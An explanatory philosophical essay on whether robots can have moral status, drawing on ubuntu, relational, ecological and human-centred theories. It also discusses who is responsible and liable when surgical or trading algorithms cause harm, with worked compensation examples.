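African philosophers disagree about how central humans should be. Kwasi Wiredu thought that what is good in general is what promotes human interests. He argued that only a human being, not gold or fine clothes, will answer a call for help. Jecker and colleagues reply that the fictional robot Klara might answer too. Sabelo Mhlambi extends the relations in ubuntu to the natural world, the ancestors and the cosmos. Horsthemke describes a similar view held by Credo Mutwa, a Zulu traditional healer, who believed that Africans in the past did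 not think themselves superior to animals and trees. Metz's theory makes relations with humans central. He thinks it covers only sentient beings, but one of his critics argues that it should also cover plants and inanimate parts of nature.

Scholars also disagree about how relational an African account of persons should be. Muade and a co-author object that Atuire overemphasises relations, and argue that a plausible account of personhood must also include individual features. Critics of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh make a similar objection.

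### Spirits and kin

Animism is, roughly, the belief that things such as rivers, stones and tools can have a spirit or life of their own. Techno-animism extends this belief to machines. Jecker and colleagues mention a form inspired by Shinto, a Japanese religious tradition, as another view that fits the relational turn in robot ethics. They suggest that Ishiguro, "himself Japanese", may have had such views in mind when he wrote about Klara. This is rather speculative, because he has lived in Britain since he was five.

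It is unclear whether animism is a relational view in Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's sense. If a spirit lives in a robot dog whether or not anyone notices, having a spirit is a property of the dog, and an animist could use it as P in the properties approach. If treating the dog as having a spirit is instead a way of living with it, animism is much closer to their view.

We cannot tell from the Japanese funerals for AIBO robot dogs which of these the mourners believed, or whether they believed either. People can hold a ceremony because they are grateful or sad. The soldiers who worked with Boomer also held one, and no one attributes it to Shinto.

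*The Ubuntu Robot* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) describes Selma Šabanović's study of how Japanese robotics researchers talk and work. She found a relational approach to design, based on a view of the self as relational. The title of her article, *Inventing Japan's Robotics Culture*, suggests that researchers have helped to create this culture as well as inheriting it. If so, it would be a mistake to treat every Japanese robot as the product of an ancient tradition.

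*Making Kin with the Machines*, an Indigenous essay that Lewis and colleagues published in 2018, recommends kinship as a way of relating to machines, as does Puzio. Unlike the ubuntu test, kinship doesn't require anyone to earn it by being kind. A selfish cousin is still a cousin, and a newborn baby has relatives before she has done anything for them. On a test of kinship, Adam would still be a member of the family after his betrayal, though a bad one.

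However, rules about who counts as kin differ between societies, and anyone who wants to include machines must explain which rule includes them and what the machines would owe us in return. Jecker and her co-authors say that requiring consciousness for personhood does not fit "Eastern and Indigenous attitudes toward the natural world". Even if this is broadly true, it generalizes about a great many peoples, and an attitude to rivers or mountains may not extend to manufactured objects.

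### What would an ubuntu robot do?

In this article, Coeckelbergh is concerned more with what a robot is for than with its moral status. He thinks Western designers typically build social robots for individuals, for example to keep a lonely person company. An "ubuntu robot" would serve the family, group or community, which would also set its goals. He expects people would be unlikely to accept a robot companion where they still find company in the community.

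A care home could put a robot seal in one resident's bedroom and an identical one in the lounge, where several residents look after it together. On Coeckelbergh's view, these would be different robots in an important sense, because people would use them in different ways of life. The staff would also judge them differently. If each resident wanted the seal in the lounge to herself, that would count against it.

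This is a useful idea for designers, but it does not imply that anyone can wrong the seal in the lounge. Coeckelbergh describes an ubuntu robot as a member of the group only "to the extent that it is social at all". Others have used ubuntu to argue against some social robots. One such argument, described in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that we should not replace human relationships with humanoid robots, since people become more human by depending on one another. On this argument, we could consider such a replacement only once we could treat robots as the equals of other humans.

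Coeckelbergh acknowledges that a Western philosopher who borrows from African thought may simplify or romanticise it. He calls this risk "Africanism" and compares it to what Edward Said called orientalism. Ubuntu is an umbrella term for practices and values that vary between communities, and individualism is common in African cities. Coeckelbergh also considers the complaint that Africa needs clean water more than robots. He replies that the complaint can itself rest on a stereotype, and that in any case the West probably needs the ideas behind the ubuntu robot most.

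But Western ethicists who turn to ubuntu to cure Western loneliness may take only the parts that help. They may quote "I am because we are" and leave out the ancestors, or the idea that people have to earn personhood. A robot ethicist who wants to include robots may also leave out Wiredu, who put human interests first. In *Not Ecological Enough*, Gellers makes a related complaint, that Puzio misrepresents existing work on relational approaches.

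Coeckelbergh suggests that people from ubuntu cultures should ideally have a say in how designers interpret ubuntu. This would be an improvement, though those people will disagree with one another, as Wiredu and Mhlambi do. The worry applies less to Jecker's article, since two of its three authors work in Ghana and they cite many African philosophers. They note that a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines found no African or South American country represented independently of international bodies. Still, they test their account on two novels by British writers. It would be good to know what the account implies for robots that people in Accra or Johannesburg use.

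### Several ways to be a person

Jecker has since proposed a way to accept more than one of these tests. She argues that personhood is a cluster concept, meaning that different combinations of conditions are each enough to make a being a person, and no single condition is necessary. For example, one being might be a person because it is conscious and can reason, and another because of its close relationships with people.

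Jecker made this proposal in reply to the philosopher Paul Showler, who wanted to combine the relational and properties approaches. His "constrained" relational view lets properties play a limited role in justifying claims about moral status. Jecker agreed with much of this but thought the properties approach needed constraining instead. She thinks the mistake is to treat some quality as *necessary* for moral status, and that defenders of sophisticated mental capacities make it more often than defenders of relationships.

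Replying to Jecker in *Universalism, Pluralism, and the Moral Status of Social Robots* (2024), Showler is sympathetic to the cluster view but thinks it may conflict with some of her other commitments. Her verdict on Adam seems to be one of these. In 2022 she and her co-authors said that communing and pro-social virtues were necessary for personhood, which is why Adam didn't qualify despite being sentient and rational. If no condition is necessary, his failure to fit in can't be enough to exclude him, and his sentience and reason might make him a person. Jecker could say that the 2022 article only described what follows from ubuntu, but she and her co-authors also defended that view as compelling.

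Showler also disputes Jecker's claim that relational views are already suitably constrained. He thinks these views vary and that some give properties too small a role. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find existing criteria inadequate and propose another relational one.

The cluster view handles the baby and Klara well, because each can be a person for different reasons. It is less useful for excluding things. To show that a robot vacuum cleaner is not a person, we would need a complete list of the sufficient combinations and have to check that the vacuum satisfies none of them. Each entry on the list also needs its own defence. Someone who thinks that Klara's friendliness is worth nothing without feelings will not change her mind because consciousness appears elsewhere on the list.

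## How far beyond humans should moral status extend?

Puzio places dogs, bacteria and robots in the same house as humans, but that doesn't mean a person can wrong all of them. A river, a robot pet and a robot arm that welds car doors all affect human lives. To decide which of them have moral status, we need a rule for where moral status stops. Gellers thinks an ecological theory could supply what Puzio's approach lacks, and the two debated this in 2024.

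### The exchange between Gellers and Puzio

Gellers objects that Puzio studies ethical concepts, such as agency, when she needs an ethical system. He suggests that she start from a theory such as care ethics, deep ecology or New Materialism. Deep ecologists think the natural world has value whether or not humans can use it. New Materialists think all matter, living or not, has some capacity to act.

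Suppose a council has to decide whether a company may drain a marsh to build a robot factory. Puzio's account of agency might help the councillors notice how much the town relies on the marsh to keep its cellars dry. A deep ecologist would add a different kind of reason, that the marsh matters regardless of its use to people.

Puzio asks Gellers to explain how concepts differ from systems, and replies that starting from one of his theories would not have let her criticise robot ethics from within. This is a good defence of her article, though it doesn't help the council decide about the marsh. She doesn't need deep ecology to show that robot ethicists misunderstand agency, and starting from it would have given readers who reject it an excuse to stop reading.

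Gellers also says that Puzio overlooks disagreements within ubuntu and environmental ethics, and neglects earlier work on moral status, including his own book and that of the philosopher Mary Anne Warren. Puzio replies that she knows about the disagreements and chose the positions most relevant to her argument. She had also mentioned that there were more than two approaches. Her reply is reasonable, but omitting Warren matters because she had already proposed in 1997 that moral status be judged by properties and relations together, so robot ethicists never had to choose between the two.

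One of these disputes bears directly on the limits of moral status. In *Robot rights?*, Coeckelbergh appealed to properties as they appear to "us". Gellers reads "us" as including the non-human world. On that reading, we might have to consider how a robot dog appears to a real dog. Puzio finds this interesting but vague. She asks how it would work and doubts that we should try to identify an animal's perspective on properties.

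She may be too pessimistic about that. If the real dog sniffs the robot and walks off, we learn something about how the robot appears to a dog. It is harder to know how to use this information, since dogs also walk away from tortoises, and rivers don't perceive anything.

Gellers's main complaint in *Not Ecological Enough* is that the eco-relational approach is insufficiently ecological. He argues that machines should gain moral consideration through their place in the larger environment and their importance to it. Puzio agrees that robot ethics should be ecologically sound as well as eco-relational. She also accepts that the practical consequences still need work, but thinks Gellers has the same problem. She calls his book a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how anyone could apply its framework, and cites a reviewer with the same concern.

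### Gellers's framework

In *Rights for Robots*, Gellers (2021) first looks for a single test of moral or legal status but does not find one. Intelligence has no agreed definition. Arguments from human dignity tend to be circular because they rely on the premise that humans are special. Anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in other things, varies from person to person and puts anything that looks unlike a human at a disadvantage. Kinship avoids that bias, but a judge in a country with several cultures would not know whose idea of kinship to use.

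Gellers concludes that properties and relations are both necessary, but that no single property or relation is enough by itself. He replaces the single test with six categories that help to determine four kinds of personhood.

| Kind of personhood | What is relevant to it |
|---|---|
| Psychological | Mentality: consciousness, intentionality and sentience |
| Moral | Autonomy: intelligence, rationality, responsibility and will |
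| Relational | Contextuality: how the entity fits into society and the ecosystem; physicality: what it is made of and how it appears to others |
| Legal | Capacity: the ability to hold rights and burdens; utility: practical reasons for treating it as a person |

Gellers uses "moral personhood" in a broad sense. A moral person may be a moral patient without being a moral agent, and need not return the duties that others have towards it. The categories also influence one another. For example, an entity's relations affect its chances of counting as a moral person.

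Gellers describes his tools as "menus, not quadratic equations". Each category can matter more in some cases than in others, and he sets no minimum for any of them.

Gellers adds a "critical environmental ethic", which covers everything vulnerable within a shared ecology, whether natural or artificial. Its basic rule, adapted from Leopold, is that something is right when it tends to bring inclusion, compassion and resilience to all present in that ecology, and wrong when it tends otherwise. Gellers still wants some limit, and he rejects Floridi's information ethics, which treats morally significant entities as forms of information, because he thinks it includes too much.

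### The burglar and the robot dog

Gellers applies his framework to two imaginary cases. In one, a man hits his humanoid sex robot on the subway. In the other, an elderly woman lives alone with Fi-Do, a robot dog. She has lost much of her sight but hears well, and she talks to Fi-Do all day. It barks back and cuddles up to her on the couch. While she is out buying groceries, a burglar steals some valuables, including Fi-Do's charging station, and Fi-Do runs out of power and stops moving.

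Gellers would start with the woman's relationship to Fi-Do to determine whether the burglar violated its rights. She has named it and feels close to it. It yelps when it runs into a wall, so it may seem to her to have feelings, even if it does not seem to have intentions. Her society might attach spiritual value to dogs and to technology. Fi-Do is also vulnerable because it cannot run without its charger. Making it a legal person might deter burglars or encourage people to treat live animals better.

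Gellers then says that legislators or judges could specify any rights Fi-Do might have. He does not say whether it has any, so Puzio seems right that the framework is hard to apply.

He could reply that judges often weigh many factors without a formula, as in custody cases. But a custody judge weighs the factors to decide what would be best for the child, whereas the factors in Fi-Do's case are relevant to different questions. The woman's affection helps to show how badly the burglar wronged *her*, and deterrence would benefit other elderly people. Fi-Do's vulnerability is the only factor that seems to concern Fi-Do, and even that is doubtful. Suppose the woman buys a new charger the next day and Fi-Do starts up again. A real dog left without food for a day would have been hungry, but it is hard to say what was bad about the day for Fi-Do.

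The framework is more useful as a list of things to investigate. A judge who thought only about sentience might treat the case as merely the theft of a charger and miss how much the woman had lost.

### Which relationships count?

Gellers mentions that in 2019 YouTube's algorithm began removing videos of robots fighting one another, on the grounds that they showed cruelty to animals. Most people would call this a mistake, and we should be able to use a rule about the limits of moral status to decide whether they are right. The robots' relationships with their builders and with each other aren't enough to settle the question, since Puzio grants that anything can be a relationship on some understandings.

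Being part of a relationship of dependence does not seem to be enough to give something moral status, since humans depend on electricity substations, which presumably have none. Requiring that the thing depend on us, as Fi-Do does, would still include sourdough starters. Dependence is more useful for deciding who should look after something that already matters. A baby's parents owe it more than strangers do because it relies on them, but an orphan matters just as much as a baby with parents.

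Reciprocity is a more demanding criterion. It would exclude the substation and the sourdough, but also newborn babies, which is one reason Gellers rejects it. It might include a chatbot that thanks its users, unless the thanks must be sincere.

### Ecological role

Gellers's commentary suggests that we look at what a machine contributes to the environment. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj, in *Consider the Xenobot*, describe a related argument by the scholar Migle Laukyte, which goes roughly like this:

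1. Deep ecologists already accept that non-living things, such as rivers, deserve moral consideration.
2. AI systems are non-living too.
3. The whole environment is valuable in itself, and so are its parts.
4. Technology is part of our environment.
5. There is no meaningful separation between the natural and the artificial environment.
6. So AI systems can deserve moral consideration.

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj find the argument attractive, but they point out in a note that deep ecology does not easily support moral status for robots. Deep ecologists include rivers because rivers came into being independently of humans. AI systems did not, so deep ecologists have a good reason to reject step 5. The argument also seems to prove too much, because plastic bags are part of our environment too.

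A more selective rule would include only things that benefit the environment. Leopold judged right and wrong by whether something helps keep the community of living things whole, stable and beautiful. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj apply this standard to xenobots, tiny biological machines that are designed by a computer and built by scientists from frog embryo cells. Xenobots can move, heal after damage and make copies of themselves. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj say that if xenobots could also clean up the environment, they would deserve moral consideration for that reason. They admit that xenobots cannot do this yet and may never be able to.

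A creature does not need a useful ecological role to have moral status. Rabbits have done great damage to Australian ecosystems, but they still suffer when poisoned.

It isn't clearly sufficient either. If an artificial reef shelters fish, we have a good reason not to smash it, but the reason may be that doing so would harm the fish. A holist, who thinks that the ecosystem itself has moral status, could say that the reef matters as part of the ecosystem. But a kidney is part of a person and has no moral status of its own. Leopold's standard is also about what makes something right, and we can accept it without using it to decide who can be wronged.

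### What can be harmed?

The capacity to be harmed is the most promising of these rules, because if nothing could be bad for a thing, it is hard to see how anyone could wrong it. But "harm" has several meanings. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj say that having interests may mean being able to become better or worse off, having an idea of the good that others can frustrate, or having an existence or identity that others can help or hinder.

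Hoły-Łuczaj has defended a view based on existence and identity. She thinks artefacts deserve moral consideration because of their "affectability", meaning that humans can influence them. A robot is a physical individual, and someone who breaks it up interferes with its interest in continuing to exist. On this view, YouTube's algorithm was partly right, but so was Müller's society of pencil-worshippers, because a pencil can also be broken. The view also excludes digital artefacts, because they have no physical integrity to damage. A program with no body of its own would therefore lack the moral status a pencil has, even if the program could feel pain.

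If harm means something bad for an entity from its own point of view, far fewer entities have moral status. The dog does, but the river, the pencils and the fighting robots do not. This may well be the right answer, but it amounts to the properties approach with sentience as the property.

A middle position is that a living thing can be harmed without feeling anything. A tree does badly if its roots rot, and this seems true whether or not anyone wants the tree to do well. A xenobot might also be harmed in this way. It is harder to say the same of the river. The plants and fish in it can do badly, but we would need to explain what it means for the river itself to do badly, beyond changing in ways that people dislike.

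A relational theorist could say that relations determine what counts as harm. People who regard a river as an ancestor see filling it with concrete as an attack, while a developer sees it as construction work. But this brings back the problem of which of them is right. Relationships can affect what harms something, as when a dog pines for its owner, but we can still think that the harm matters because the dog can suffer.

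### Letting things in cheaply

The philosopher Benjamin Hale separates three questions about moral status: which entities we should consider, what we should consider about them, and how much weight to give it. Separating these questions makes it tempting to consider almost every entity and leave the hard choices until later.

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj similarly argue that xenobots deserve consideration simply because they are physical individuals that others can damage or destroy. They say we should then consider everything xenobots can do, including healing and copying themselves, whether or not we call them alive. They conclude that it is wrong to stop a xenobot from doing these things unless we have a justification. They leave open how much weight a xenobot's interests should have against those of humans and natural beings.

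This avoids a long argument about whether xenobots are alive. But suppose a scientist wants to destroy a thousand of them because she needs the dish. If that is a good enough reason, granting xenobots moral status gives them very little protection. If it isn't, we need to know why they matter more than a clean dish. It can't just be because they exist, since the dish exists too. The reason would presumably be some feature of xenobots, such as their ability to repair themselves, and we would still have to explain why that feature matters morally.

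### Energy, mining and waste

According to Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj, environmental philosophers tend to portray artefacts as harmful to the environment, because making them uses up natural resources, running them causes pollution, and people eventually throw them away. This raises the question of whether these harms count against giving a robot moral status.

The harm that a being or its production causes does not generally affect its moral status. Cows produce methane and humans produce a lot of carbon dioxide, but nobody concludes that we can't wrong a cow or a human. If a robot could suffer, its suffering would be just as bad if its battery contained cobalt from a terrible mine. The mine gives us a reason not to build the robot, or to build it differently, for the sake of the people who work there or live nearby.

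A robot's environmental footprint matters if its moral status depends on its ecological role. A robot that picks litter out of a lagoon may do more damage elsewhere, through the mines that supplied its metals and the dump where it ends up. Someone would have to add up its effects over its whole life. Gellers's treatment of Fi-Do doesn't attempt this. It includes the society's beliefs about dogs and technology but not the source of the battery, a surprising omission for an ecological approach.

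The footprint also affects how many such robots we should make. If Fi-Do had a strong claim to stay switched on, somebody would have to supply electricity and spare parts for as long as it lasted, which would leave people and animals somewhat worse off. Anyone who thinks robots could have moral status therefore has another reason to be careful about making millions of them.

Hale argues that giving moral consideration to an artefact would count its materials twice, because we have already considered them in their natural form. But a xenobot can do things that the same cells would not do in a frog embryo. If it matters because of those abilities, we have not counted them before.

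Hoły-Łuczaj thinks that respect for artefacts could be good for the environment, because people who treat artefacts with care may come to treat other non-humans with care too. An owner who believed she could wrong her robot dog might repair it instead of replacing it, but she might also buy it a companion, which would use more resources. We would need evidence about what such owners do, and even good evidence would only show that it is useful to believe robots have moral status, not that the belief is true.

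### A human-centred ethics without human supremacy

Most writers in this dispute use "anthropocentric" as a criticism. Battaglia (2026), in *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions*, agrees that human interests are not the only ones that matter, but she thinks ethics should still be human-centred in another sense, because humans can be responsible for what they do.

Battaglia takes her account of responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. A company director who orders her staff to dump waste in a river usually meets this condition, while the river and the pump do not. Being human-centred therefore gives humans a burden rather than a privilege. Battaglia argues that human-centred norms are justified only if we can ultimately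 reduce them to norms of care and responsibility.

Battaglia contrasts two responses to anthropocentrism. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott wants to remove humans from the centre and treat nature as a moral community. Floridi keeps humans at the centre, but as caretakers responsible for the state of the whole system, including its artificial agents. Battaglia thinks posthumanists, who question the privileged status of humans, lack a theory of action. This is a fair criticism of anyone who attributes agency very widely, because even if the river, the pump and the director all act, we still need to say which of them should have acted differently.

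Battaglia also criticises official human-centred ethics, such as the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, which rely on fundamental rights and human dignity. She thinks this approach assumes the special status of humans instead of justifying it, and that nature and future generations are then added to the list of concerns as extra items.

Battaglia's defence convincingly explains who has to do the caring, but it is much less helpful on who should receive the care. A fire brigade is central to how a town deals with fires, but that doesn't mean it should save the firefighters' houses first. Battaglia would presumably agree, since she wants a theory of value that includes the natural world and future technologies. Yet she also writes that moral obligations arise primarily from our relationships with other human beings, and it is unclear how we could owe a river anything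 on that basis.

Part of her answer is that we should pay attention to moral emotions. She draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued that resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are essential to how we hold one another responsible. Battaglia adds that we can direct such attitudes at ourselves. The director may feel guilty about the river without any response from it. Battaglia also suggests that animals, ecosystems or artificial agents could in principle take part in the practice of holding one another responsible, though she says we would have to rethink it.

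Emotions are an unreliable guide to moral status because engineers design robot pets, unlike rivers, to arouse them. Fi-Do's owner may care more about it than about a river she has never seen. Battaglia thinks we are responsible for our emotions towards other entities, so she can say that some emotions are mistaken. But to identify which ones, she would need the kind of rule that none of the earlier candidates provided.

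### Four cases

The table applies five positions to a robot pet, a factory arm, a dog and a river. The robot pet and the factory arm are present-day machines, which almost certainly feel nothing. The properties approach here takes sentience to be necessary and sufficient for moral status. The ubuntu account has no row because it is mainly about who is a person. The authors seldom discuss all four cases, so many of the verdicts are inferences from their arguments, and supporters of these positions might dispute some of them. Even where the verdict is "no", there can be indirect reasons to protect the thing.

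| Position | Robot pet | Factory arm | Dog | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties approach | No, because it feels nothing | No, for the same reason | Yes, even if nobody knows it exists | No, though the fish may have it |
| Relational approach | Possibly, if people encounter it as more than a machine | Unlikely while people treat it as equipment | Yes where people live with dogs as companions; harder to defend where they do not | Possibly, but people who use it as a drain also have a relation to it |
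| Eco-relational approach | Undecided, because being entangled with humans is not enough | Undecided, even if it shares in hybrid actions | Probably, but the approach still has to say which relations matter | Probably, with the same gap |
| Gellers's framework | Eligible, depending on its owner, its society and its surroundings | A weak case, but no threshold rules it out | A strong case in most of the categories | A strong case because of its place in the ecosystem, despite having no mind |
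| Battaglia's human-centred ethics | Open in principle; humans answer for how they make and treat it | Open in principle; humans answer for what it does | Yes, as something humans should care for | Yes, though the reason is less clear |

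## If agency is shared between humans and robots, who is responsible for harm?

Robot-assisted surgery is one of Puzio's examples of a hybrid action. On her view, the robot changes what the surgeon can see and how precisely she can cut, so the surgeon and the robot perform the operation together. Few people will care how to divide the credit for a successful operation, but a patient who wakes up with a damaged nerve will want to know whose fault it was and who will pay.

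The main worry in Jecker's 2024 commentary on Puzio is who is responsible for harm if humans and robots share agency, though it is easy to read more into the commentary than it says.

### Jecker's argument

In outline, Jecker argues as follows:

1. On Puzio's view, several agents share agency and responsibility for an action.
2. Ethics and law usually assign agency and responsibility to self-contained individuals. They appeal to individuals' intentions, and assume that one autonomous person can be solely responsible for what she does.
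3. So Puzio's view disrupts ordinary ethics and law.

A court deciding whether a surgeon was negligent looks at what she knew, what she intended and what a careful surgeon would have done in her place. If she and a robot made a harmful cut together, the court is examining only part of what made the cut.

Jecker suggests that it might be best to speak of persons as extremely relational in metaphysics, while continuing to use simpler notions and hold individuals accountable in ethics and law. On this approach, the court would not have to let the surgeon go.

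This is less evasive than it may sound, because lawyers often use simplifications. People don't suddenly acquire good judgement when they turn eighteen, but a fixed voting age works much better than having officials interview every voter.

However, a simplification has to be close enough to the truth for its purpose. If the surgeon guided every movement of the robot, treating her as solely responsible does little harm. But if the robot moved by itself and she had no time to stop it, the claim that she caused the injury is false, and she could lose her licence because of it.

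### Can metaphysics leave ethics alone?

Jecker supports the separation by citing the philosopher Alex Barber. She takes him to suggest that when metaphysics and ordinary ethics conflict, we may have to change our ethics but not our metaphysics. This would be an odd reason for leaving ethics and law as they are, because on that view, if Puzio is right about persons, we should expect to change our ethics.

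Barber's view is also slightly different. In *Is Metaphysics Immune to Moral Refutation?*, Barber (2019) answers that "it all depends". He accepts that moral beliefs cannot refute a scientific theory. If a marine biologist finds evidence that fish can suffer, we cannot rebut it by arguing that we may eat fish and that fish therefore cannot suffer. Some metaphysical theories are enough like science that moral beliefs cannot refute them either. Others are what Barber calls forensic, meaning that they are meant partly to help answer moral or legal questions. John Locke, for example, wanted a theory of personal identity that would help us decide whom to punish. If his theory implied that we should punish the wrong people, that would be a good objection to it.

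Barber compares this to the difference between sound level and noise. An engineer can measure the sound level of a neighbour's radio without knowing whether it annoys anybody, but whether the sound is noise depends partly on whether it does. He mentions "person" and "agency" as concepts that are arguably more like noise.

On Barber's view, ethics can also give us reason to revise our metaphysics. Suppose Puzio's account of agency implied that nobody is ever to blame for anything. We could accept this, deny that it follows, question the science behind the account, or reject the account because it fits badly with basic moral principles. Barber does not offer the option of keeping both the account and ordinary blame by treating them as separate matters.

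It seems best to deny that sharing agency removes human responsibility. Even if a surgeon shares her agency with a robot, she may still be to blame for something.

### Puzio's reply

Puzio answers that relational approaches belong in both applied ethics and law, so we should not look for a gap between them. She supports this with legal research that already takes relationships with non-humans seriously. Kurki argues that the law's division between persons and things is much more layered than it looks. Bernet Kempers observes that more and more European jurisdictions treat animals as something other than things. Mamak wants criminal law to protect people's relationships with robots, and Mocanu suggests giving AI systems "partial legal capacity".

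These examples show that lawyers can rethink old categories, but most of them concern the status of animals and machines, not who pays for damage. Mamak's proposal might help a court deal with a man who smashes somebody's companion robot, but it would not help with a robot that damages a patient's nerve. Mocanu's proposal is more relevant, since something with partial legal capacity might have some legal duties, though we would still need to know what happens when it breaches them.

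Puzio also acknowledges that none of these approaches has fully implemented a deeper relational view. In a footnote, she adds that most remain anthropocentric and that many rely on properties such as sentience or intelligence. So we cannot tell from these approaches how courts that adopted her view would assign responsibility.

She is right, though, that keeping the gap would have a drawback. A court that always looks for one person at the controls will often settle on the surgeon as the person who was standing nearest. A judge who thinks of the operation as a hybrid action has more reason to ask for the robot's records, the hospital's training schedule and the maker's software updates, and can do so without believing that the robot is responsible.

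### A stronger claim that Jecker does not make

Someone could go further than Jecker and claim that relational views make it impossible to regulate harm at all. She does not say this, and her proposal assumes that courts will go on holding people to account. The following is a reconstruction of how the claim might go:

1. To regulate harm fairly, courts must attach consequences to what particular people did.
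2. To do this, they must be able to separate each person's contribution from everything else that contributed.
3. If humans always act together with non-humans, courts can never separate the contributions.
4. So if humans always act together with non-humans, nobody can regulate harm fairly.

The third step is false as it stands. A burglar may need a crowbar, and Puzio could say that the crowbar shapes what the burglar can do, but a court can easily work out what the burglar contributed. Sometimes the contributions are inseparable. If a surgeon and a robot correct each other's movements many times a second, the records may not show which of them went wrong. But this depends on the particular machine and its records, and doesn't follow from the general claim that non-humans are always involved.

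The second step is also doubtful. If two men push a rival's car off a cliff, we can blame both without measuring how hard each pushed, and neither can claim to be only half guilty because the other did half the pushing. Shares of blame, unlike shares of a bill, don't have to add up to a total. A surgeon who operates while drunk is therefore fully to blame for doing so, however much of the cutting the robot did.

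The first step leaves out what regulators do before anyone is hurt. They can license surgeons, test robots and ban dangerous ones without deciding whose action would count as causing a future injury.

### Causing, being blameworthy and being liable

Much of the difficulty comes from using "responsible" in three senses, to mean causing harm, being blameworthy, or being liable, which is having a legal duty to pay compensation. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may cause an accident without being blameworthy. Someone who drives home drunk is blameworthy even if they cause no harm. An employer may be liable for an accident that a careless employee caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

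A surgical robot can cause harm, but it presumably cannot be blameworthy, at least if blame requires the ability to respond to reasons, as it does on the account Battaglia uses. Legislators decide whether it can be liable, but making it liable does not compensate an injured patient unless the robot has money.

In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, the legal scholars Beckers and Teubner (2023) describe a real case in which these senses of responsibility diverge. A Hong Kong tycoon, Samathur Li, sued an investment broker over a supercomputer called K1, which was meant to predict American stock futures from the mood of investors online. On 14 February 2018, Li lost over $20 million on a single order. K1's decision caused the loss, but K1 was hardly blameworthy. Beckers and Teubner think that if the people involved had fulfilled their duties, nobody was liable under existing law.

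Jecker's worry is mostly about blame, since she is concerned with intentions, but her proposal to keep metaphysics separate works better for liability. Legislators can make a hospital pay because it can buy insurance, without claiming that the hospital performed the surgery. They have much less freedom with blame, because blaming a surgeon involves a claim about what she did and what she could have known, and a theory of agency may show that the claim is wrong.

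### Who pays the patient?

Suppose the patient's damaged nerve costs him 100,000 euros in treatment and lost wages. The surgeon ignored a warning, the hospital gave her too little training, the maker was slow to fix a software fault, and the robot chose the angle of the cut. A court today would probably attribute the robot's choice to the surgeon, the hospital or the maker. But suppose a court took shared agency literally and assigned 20 per cent of the responsibility to the surgeon, 10 per cent to the hospital, 30 per cent to the maker and 40 per cent to the robot. All these figures are invented.

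Under *several* liability, each party owes only its own share. Under *joint* liability, which lawyers often call "joint and several", the patient can claim the whole sum from any liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others. The last column assumes that the three parties with money divide the robot's share in proportion to their own shares.

| Party | Share | Pays under several liability | Finally pays under joint liability |
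|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 20% | €20,000 | €33,333 |
| Hospital | 10% | €10,000 | €16,667 |
| Maker | 30% | €30,000 | €50,000 |
| Robot | 40% | €0 | €0 |
| **Patient receives** | | **€60,000** | **€100,000** |

Under several liability, the robot's 40,000 euro share goes unpaid because the robot owns nothing, so the patient would have been better off if the court had not treated agency as shared with the robot. If the maker is also bankrupt, the patient receives only 30,000 euros.

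Under joint liability, the patient receives full compensation as long as one liable party can pay. The figures in the last column are each party's share divided by 0.6, the fraction left once the robot is excluded. Under a different contribution rule, a hospital that paid the patient could recover only what the surgeon and the maker originally owed. It would get 50,000 euros back and lose 50,000, although its own share was only 10,000. This seems harsh, but the hospital chose to use the robot and could have insured itself, while the patient was unconscious.

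Joint liability does not help the victim if nobody besides the robot is liable. Suppose the surgeon, the hospital and the maker all took proper care, and the court assigns the whole injury to the robot. The patient then gets nothing under either rule. This is the case in which sharing agency with machines could leave victims without compensation.

The law could require the robot to carry insurance, but the hospital or the maker would presumably have to pay the premiums. It would be simpler to assign the robot no liability, even if it did much of the cutting. In the original case, the three remaining parties would then owe the amounts in the last column. But if all three took proper care, the court would need another reason to make one of them pay.

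### Three liability regimes

In their 2021 book, *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*, Beckers and Teubner argue against applying one rule to every machine. They also oppose writing separate rules for lawnmowers, surgical robots and kitchen appliances, because politicians would then regulate whatever happened to be in the news. They instead propose three regimes based on how humans and algorithms work together.

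| Regime | When it applies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Principal–agent (vicarious) liability | Someone delegates a task that requires autonomous decisions. The algorithm breaches a duty of care, in a way that no programmer could foresee or explain, and this causes damage. | The user who delegated the task |
| Enterprise liability | Humans and machines work so closely together that nobody can attribute an unlawful decision to either, but their collective decision caused damage. | The people and companies behind the machine, starting with the producer |
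| Fund liability | Neither of the other regimes applies. Interconnected algorithms breach a duty and together cause damage. | A fund, which the industry finances |

Li's case falls under the first regime. If the broker had delegated his duties to K1, he would be liable for its breaches as if it were a human assistant. Li would not have to prove that the broker himself had been careless.

To illustrate the second regime, Beckers and Teubner adapt the story of the Panama Papers, in which journalists used software to sort a huge number of documents about tax. Suppose the journalists accuse an innocent company, although the software worked as intended and they checked its results diligently. Nobody can find a single wrongful act, but the software and the journalists have together done something wrong. The company could sue the news organisation or the software's producer, and whichever it sued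 could then recover money from the others. How much each owes depends on how much it benefits from the arrangement and how much control it has.

The third regime covers cases like the 2010 "flash crash" on the American stock market. One trader's false orders helped set it off, but much of the damage seems to have come from similarly programmed trading algorithms that reinforced one another. Beckers and Teubner would compensate the victims from a fund, but only if the algorithms had broken some rule, since investors ordinarily have to accept the risk of falling prices. The authority supervising the fund could also order firms to slow their algorithms down.

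Slight changes to the surgery case show when each of the three regimes applies. If the hospital lets the robot close the wound by itself, and the robot stitches through a nerve, the hospital pays the full 100,000 euros as the user. If the surgeon and the robot guide each other's movements throughout and nobody can tell whose decision caused the injury, the patient can claim from the maker first. If robots in fifty hospitals keep adjusting to one another's data until they all cut too deeply, the fund pays.

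The robot does not pay in any of these cases. Beckers and Teubner would give it a limited legal status in the first case, but only so that its mistakes count as breaches of the hospital's duties.

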